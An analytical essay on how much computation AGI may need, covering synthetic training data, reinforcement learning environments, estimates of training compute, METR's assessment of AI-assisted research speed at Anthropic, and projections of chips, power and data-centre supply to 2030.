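*Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) describes experiments that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of language models over several generations, each on the output of the one before it. A model's output contains too few rare cases, so the next model sees fewer of them and produces fewer still, until the text becomes uniform or nonsensical. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every generation's training data, the damage was minor.

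Developers don't train in a closed loop like this, so the experiments are better evidence about careless use of web text than about synthetic data in general. Such carelessness is still a risk. The AI Downside reports that Pew found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch. DeepSeek filters its web data to remove text that looks automatically generated.

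Developers now commonly train models on synthetic text deliberately. Synthetic text made up 40 percent of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, and rewritten web pages made up another 15 percent. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for Trinity Large as a mix of curated web text and synthetic data. Arcee, an American company, generated over 8 trillion of the model's 17 trillion training tokens. The French company Pleias trained small models entirely on synthetic text that it generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

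These models work, so the strongest fears about synthetic data are unfounded. But rewriting an article adds no facts to it, and a student model trained on a teacher model's output still depends on the data that trained the teacher. Synthetic data can go beyond what people have written only if there is some way to tell good output from bad.

### Environments that check the answer

In some fields, a program can check the results. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, tests show whether code runs, and the rules of a game determine who won. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself, and surpassed the best existing programs.

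Reinforcement learning also generates training data for language models. A developer builds an environment, such as a simulated office with a spreadsheet, and a program checks whether the model finished its task. The *Kimi K2* (2025) technical report describes a large pipeline for generating practice tasks that use software tools, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The supply of such data depends on computing power and the number of environments people build, not on how much text people have written.

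A model learns little from each attempt, because a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. If the model never succeeds, it also has no successful behavior to reinforce. Environments therefore work best on a model that can already do a task occasionally, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes reinforcement learning as a way of drawing out abilities that came from pretraining. Magic's results fit this description. Its largest model scored above 90 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2 percent as much computation as its pretraining. AlphaZero is a counterexample because it learned without pretraining, but its games had simple rules and a clear winner.

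### What a child learns from

A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are about 26 trillion words, or 260,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that counting words misses most of what children learn from, because they learn by interacting with the physical world. In 2024 he estimated how much data they see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. At ten bytes per fibre per second:

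16,000 × 3,600 s × 2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 10^15 bytes

DeepSeek's training text is about 1.3 × 10^14 bytes, so by this estimate a small child has already taken in several times more data than the model. In later versions of the estimate, LeCun assumed one byte per fibre per second, which makes the two amounts roughly equal.

The usual objection is that most of these bytes are redundant, because what a child sees changes little in a tenth of a second. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn to predict data that has some regularity. Both points are sound, so a byte count is a poor measure of how much useful data a child receives. At Epoch's rate of 30 tokens per second of video, the same 16,000 hours come to 1.7 billion tokens. Dividing LeCun's byte count by four gives over 100,000 times as many. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so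 general intelligence can't depend on visual data in particular.

Researchers have tried training models on about as many words as a child encounters. BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, sets a limit of 100 million words. The first year's winning design outscored some models trained on trillions of words, though the tests mostly covered grammar and short comprehension tasks. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) describes similar experiments with networks of about 97 million parameters, trained on a 100-million-word corpus for up to ten passes. One version runs its layers four times for each token, which adds computation without adding data or parameters. Training it still takes only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly two hours on one H100, so a lack of computing power is not what keeps such models from a teenager's general abilities.

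### Did evolution supply the missing data?

People learn from far less text than current models do. This could mean that a better algorithm would need far less data, or that people inherit through evolution most of what models have to learn from data.

The second explanation can't be true in its simplest form, because the genome is far too small to hold anything like the contents of the web. People must instead inherit something compact, such as a good way of learning. They also learn algebra and programming from a few books and exercises, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

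But evolution had to search for that way of learning, and training on trillions of tokens may be how developers find a substitute. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had programmed it to. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, a child's learning should be compared with what a trained model learns afterwards, and the gap is then much smaller than a factor of 260,000.

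The comparison is also between unequal achievements. No person knows as much law, medicine and chemistry as a large model does, and some of the trillions of tokens went into that breadth. Still, most people could learn a new job in months with little data, which current models can't easily do. The human example therefore shows that AGI doesn't require trillions of tokens in principle, but not when anyone will find a method that needs fewer. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues achieved closes a small part of the gap between models and people.

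### Data that nobody has written down

Even 300 trillion tokens of text may not cover everything an AGI has to learn, because much of what people do at work never reaches the web. A published paper describes the experiment that succeeded, but rarely the months of failed attempts and changes of plan. Training environments can't easily fill this gap, because a task that takes three months in the real world provides feedback only once every three months, unless a computer can simulate it faster.

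Data on physical skills is scarce for a similar reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training. The hardware is therefore good enough, but the robots lack a system that learns as people do. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

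Patel thinks the same problem affects office work. He describes a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently, would need another training run, and the hundreds of other small judgements in the job would need more. He concludes that developers wouldn't spend so much on training environments for web browsers and Excel if they expected their models to learn on the job soon. He partly accepts the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

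Progress since he wrote has been uneven in the way his argument would suggest. The transformative abilities that OpenAI reports are in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a computer can check much of the work. Knowledge specific to one workplace lacks both a large stock of text and an easy way to check the work, and a faster computer would not provide either.

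## What trained AI systems have needed so far

Trained AI systems provide more direct evidence than brains or extrapolated curves, because people can test what each system does and compare the result with the amount of computation used to train it. But most leading developers now keep that amount secret, and no system is an undisputed AGI. Existing systems therefore show what a given amount of computation has achieved so far, but not how much AGI needs.

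### Training totals from GPT-3 to 2026

The GPT-3 figure is calculated from the model size and amount of training data that OpenAI published, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro figure from the numbers in the previous section. Epoch AI estimated the rest.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70 |
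| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 200 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 480 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 30 |

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept to that trend after Grok 4, the largest run today would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, somewhat more than Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. A developer could have done a bigger run than Grok 4's without announcing it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but companies now keep so much secret that nobody outside them can count these models.

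Little information is available about what the best models of 2026 needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size and training data are public, took less than half as much computation to train as GPT-4 but is far more capable, so raw training compute is a poor guide to ability when models are three years apart.

### How Epoch estimates a secret total

If a developer discloses a model's size and data, Epoch multiplies them, as in the 6 × N × D rule. Otherwise it may be able to work from the hardware. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at full speed for 95 days the chips would have performed

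25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 8.2 × 10^6 s ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 is a third of this, which corresponds to a believable utilisation of 33 percent.

Sometimes the only evidence of how much computation a model's training used is how much it cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

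For models with no such clues, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Because newer models need less computation for the same score, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

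Epoch AI tested this method on models with known totals, treating those totals as if they were secret. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Errors of that size are small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between estimates of AGI's needs, but they can easily reverse the order of two neighbouring models in the table.

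Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on the computation they use while running. It therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the method doesn't work for the models whose totals would be most useful. Epoch also derived its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from that model's scores, so using the figure as evidence of how scores depend on compute would be circular.

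### Why GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Another hundredfold increase, like those between earlier GPT models, would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips to the run for three months, while also needing chips to serve customers and run experiments. Only xAI was thought to have a single site big enough, so other companies would have had to spread the run over several sites.

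The other reason was that OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on top of an existing model gave gains comparable to those of a larger pretraining run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer, and a reasoning model was what it could finish in time.

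A shortage of chips explains GPT-5's size better than the view, held by some, that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that view. You's forecast was that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

The change of method is visible in benchmark results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs.

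Recent growth in time horizons weakens the link between training compute and ability. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, reports that researchers had found compute and time horizons both growing three- to fourfold a year. Horizons then began to grow faster, but compute didn't. The post concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had thought, because companies can discover new methods that use only a fraction of their training budget.

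But a method that uses little compute at first will use a lot if developers keep scaling it up. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a model's pretraining compute, the developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9 percent to the total. A second tenfold increase makes it as large as pretraining, and a third makes the total more than five times as large as it was after the second. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips. In autumn 2025, Epoch's researchers thought it could keep growing at the same rate for little more than another year, and Transformer reported that its cost was already becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

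These gains may also be narrower than those from pretraining. Epoch AI points out that the measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

Heavy use of computation at run time is now routine, at least inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, and the 90th percentile used $23,000. At $3.50 per H100-hour, those sums would rent about 29 and 270 H100s around the clock. The number of H100s actually used is probably lower, since list prices include a profit margin. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, the heaviest users may still each be occupying hardware with the peak speed of dozens of brains or more,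 though the help they get falls short of what a full colleague would provide.

### What this computation has achieved

Late-2026 models can answer most of the questions on even very difficult mathematics and exam-style tests. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5 percent to 25 percent over the same ten months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent on that exam using tools. Models have also begun to solve open research problems, according to OpenAI's Pachocki.

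Progress in software has been just as fast on METR's measure. In early 2020, models could complete tasks that take a person a few seconds, with 80 percent reliability. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of METR's latest update that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

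Models are much less reliable at the ordinary work of an AI company. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. Success also varies a lot with the kind of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
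| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35 percent success rate on shorter tasks only because people still direct the intern's work, choose the research priorities and judge the results.

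This record counts against both ends of the range of biological estimates. At the low end, if algorithms tripled in efficiency every year after 2020, Grok 4's total is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not transform the economy. At the high end, the argument for 10^38 FLOP or more was that a model would need to practise long tasks to learn them. Models now do tasks of several hours, and some original mathematics, after training that took many orders of magnitude less computation. The high estimates have lost much of their support, though they could still be right if the remaining abilities are the ones that need the most computation.

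The Direct Approach's figure of about 3 × 10^32 FLOP also looks too high, as Barnett and Besiroglu predicted. Models have produced publishable mathematics without being able to pass for human writers over a whole paper.

Whether existing computers are enough depends on the definition of AGI. For someone like Brockman, who thinks AGI has arrived, they have already been enough. The question is open if AGI must do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, which includes choosing what to work on, learning an unfamiliar job and finishing projects that last months. No one has trained a system that does those things reliably, so there is no measured total for the compute they require.

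### Measuring algorithmic progress

Converting Grok 4's total computation into 2020 terms required an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers measure this rate by fixing a level of performance and finding the least computation needed to reach it with each year's methods.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained a series of published image-recognition networks and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012. The result is easy to interpret because the task and target score stayed the same, but it covers only one fairly easy level of performance on one benchmark.

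Few developers retrain old language models in this way, so Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used statistics instead in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter or token counts for more every year. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95 percent interval: five to 14 months), so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Larger training runs improved language models more than better algorithms did.

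In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues then tried to find out which innovations had produced the gain. They estimated that Ho's work implied a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss of efficiency, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

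Most of the missing gain came from inventions that help large models more than small ones. When Gundlach and colleagues counted the value of these inventions at the scale of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. They conclude that small models have progressed much more slowly than people assumed.

This complicates every conversion of compute between years, because effective compute treats hardware and algorithms as independent. If much of the algorithmic gain appears only in larger runs, a developer that stopped enlarging its runs would also measure slower algorithmic progress.

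More recent evidence suggests fast but very uneven gains. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and price competition contributed to this fall, as did better algorithms. Magic's fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro reflects algorithmic gains more directly because it is measured in FLOP, but it applies to predicting code. Neither figure measures how quickly the computation needed for AGI is falling, because both are based on performance that some system has already reached.

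### METR's study inside Anthropic

Progress may have sped up again since late 2025, this time because AI helps with the research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

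The main measurement, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts growth since then at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including several models that Anthropic hasn't released raises the estimate, which Mowshowitz notes was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

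Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet work on its own. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

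Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out computing power in general, because researchers also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more chips. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

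To speed up progress 1.9-fold, AI would have to make research labour 3.2 times as productive if research compute stayed on its old path. If compute rose in step with labour, a 1.9-fold increase in both would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The formula's exponents are assumptions, but on his account a shortage of chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as training runs.

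The formula also casts doubt on how productive Anthropic's staff say AI makes them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the formula, twelvefold labour would give 3.9-fold progress even with no extra chips. Either the users overestimate the effect, or too few people had the newest model for long enough to affect the scores.

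The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 that doesn't involve AI assistance. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, though METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks.

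Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which are needed to estimate future compute needs. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The 1.9-fold figure is the best public estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, and the 80 percent figure is an informed opinion.

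### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's study measures how fast scores are rising on well-specified tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such scores greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside the two companies, sorted by how long each task would take a person. AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

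Estimates from benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer than the real-world figures. Part of the difference comes from how METR measures the length of a task. It times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three to four times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart, so the gap is widening.

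The 80 percent threshold makes the gap look especially large. If one task in seven fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as missing permissions, an agent can reach 80 percent only on tasks so short that it hardly ever fails for other reasons. OpenAI's agents do much better at a 50 percent threshold, since they complete nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam's allowance for bad instructions and tools corrects for some of this effect, but its size is uncertain. The data also come from two companies, and Google's cover a single period.

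Naam and METR could both be right. An assistant that can be trusted alone for only 16 minutes could still double the speed of research if people check its work and use many copies at once. But Naam's figures are a serious problem for anyone who calculates AGI's compute requirement from benchmark time horizons, as the AI Futures Model does. Each doubling of the horizon has taken about four times as much effective compute, by the rough calculation in the section on scaling laws. Raising real-world horizons 33- to 41-fold, to match the benchmark ones, would then take 1,100 to 1,700 times as much. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, so this would take about three years at that rate, or longer if real-world horizons keep growing more slowly than benchmark ones.

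## How far existing technology can expand supply by 2030

Hardware contributed part of the recent growth in effective compute, and hardware compute can keep growing for some years with existing types of chips. A developer can buy more chips, buy faster ones, run them for longer, or store numbers in fewer bits. The number and speed of chips have grown steadily, but a developer can gain from longer runs and lower precision only once or twice.

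### Where the growth comes from

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 57 machines that were among the ten fastest for AI when they started work between 2019 and early 2025. The machines' 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips in each machine and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. The speed of company-owned machines grew faster, at 3.0-fold a year when each is rated at its fastest precision. Training runs also got 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying these two rates gives 4.2-fold a year, which matches the growth in computation used to train the largest models from 2018 to 2024.

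*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same growth in speed per chip across Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. The last column extends the paper's rates over four years.

| Property of a chip | Doubling time, years | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 7 times |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | 5 times |
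| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 | 2 to 4 times |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.3 times |
| Price | 5.03 | 1.7 times |
| Power use | 15 | 1.2 times |

At these rates, a program in 2030 would have to do three times as many operations on each byte to keep a chip busy. Generating text for a few users at a time, which depends on bandwidth, would speed up much less than training.

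The 16-bit growth rate may also be hard to sustain. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and special units for multiplying matrices in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that gain equals 14 percent a year. Without it, growth would have been about 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

There is less left to gain from lowering precision. Most leading developers have probably already doubled their computing speed by moving to 8 bits. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that chip makers can keep cutting bits, so they measure progress at each precision separately. "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress, mixes precisions and gives a rate of improvement nearly double theirs.

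Training runs can't keep getting longer either. If their length kept growing 1.4-fold a year, they would last 16 months by 2030. A developer that commits to a run that long misses the better algorithms that appear in the meantime. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely.

The world's supply of chips is still growing fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

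### Epoch's forecast from 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. The largest run at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at that rate would bring that to 2 × 10^29. Epoch estimated the largest run possible under each of four limits, assuming the run lasted two to nine months and one company could use 10 to 40 percent of the available power and chips.

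| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit larger runs. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a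 factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

### The limits two years later

Power capacity at single sites has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. In early 2025 no campus was publicly known to exceed 1 gigawatt, but Colossus 2 now has about 1.25 gigawatts for its IT equipment alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Two more doublings would bring the record to 5 gigawatts in 2028.

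The national total is also ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI had expected the United States to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The 96 sites that Epoch tracks already have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If they hold the same share of the world's AI power as of its computing capacity (46 percent), the world has about 33 gigawatts. The United States already has about 25 of those if it still has the three-quarters share that Pilz and colleagues found.

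Grid connections were the main reason for caution about expanding supply in 2024. New power plants waited five years on average to connect, transmission lines took about ten years to build, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Some developers have avoided the wait by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that xAI ran Colossus on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Gas plants take less than two years to build. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all its own power stations would add only about 40 percent to a developer's chip costs in 2030.

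Chip production is also on course. Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each by 44 percent, so total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The measured growth of 2.5-fold is in the upper half of that range. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimate is that one company could devote 26 percent of the world's chips to such a run, in which case the world would need about 77 million H100-equivalents. It has roughly 34 million now and would pass 77 million around the end of 2027 at the present rate.

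The steps that most limited AI chip production in 2024 were making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor. Memory makers increased their output of high-bandwidth memory partly by converting capacity used for ordinary memory. This helps explain why, as ITPro reported in 2026, buyers outside the large cloud companies were struggling to get memory. The shortage seems to have hurt those buyers more than it has slowed AI data centres.

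Data looks like a tighter limit than it did. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's later estimate of the usable text. The 2024 forecast relied on images and video to fill the gap, but Epoch could only estimate that an image was worth between 2 and 290 tokens of text. Synthetic data might also fill the gap, but Epoch roughly calculates that generating enough good text would take about as much computation as the training itself, doubling the total.

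Nobody has yet tested the limit that delays place on the size of a training run. Epoch AI estimated it much as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did, but allowed for longer delays between servers and larger batches, of 60 million tokens. On those assumptions, a nine-month run could use at most about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, 14,000 times the largest known run. Epoch suggested larger servers as one way to raise the limit, and Nvidia's 72-chip racks now provide them.

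A developer could also spread one training run over distant sites. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update to the model needs two trips. At that speed, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Bandwidth is a stricter limit. With one 2024 network switch per site, the largest run would be 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch expected sites to have more switches, and faster ones, by 2030, which would raise the limit to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 across several sites.

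### Planned sites

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But it expected no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. The 2030 figures below are Epoch's estimates as Kiplinger reports them.

| Site | Next large stage, H100-equivalents | In 2030, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
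| Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million, October 2027 | not in the top five |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | 3.5 million, November 2027 | 3.7 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million, January 2028 | 4.1 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 0.9 million, February 2027 | 4.5 million |
| Stargate Shackelford (OpenAI) | 0.3 million, January 2027 | 4.6 million |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | | 5.1 million |

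By extending their trends, Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest site would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and 20 million in June 2030. Colossus 2 has more than twice the 2026 figure, but the largest site planned for 2030 would have only a quarter of the 2030 figure. Growth won't necessarily slow, because companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years and may not yet have announced the largest sites of 2030. SpaceX, for example, has further plans that could, according to Kiplinger, move it up the ranking.

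### Cost and opposition

The two Stargate sites will cost about $60 billion each, according to Kiplinger, which is low for their planned capacity at present prices. Epoch AI put the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, Stargate New Mexico would cost $255 billion. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar improves by 41 percent a year, and four years of improvement at that rate would reduce the cost to about $65 billion. The planned capacity therefore seems to depend on chips that Nvidia and its rivals have not yet made.

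Spending on this scale already strains the largest companies. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. In June it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings. A later Epoch study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

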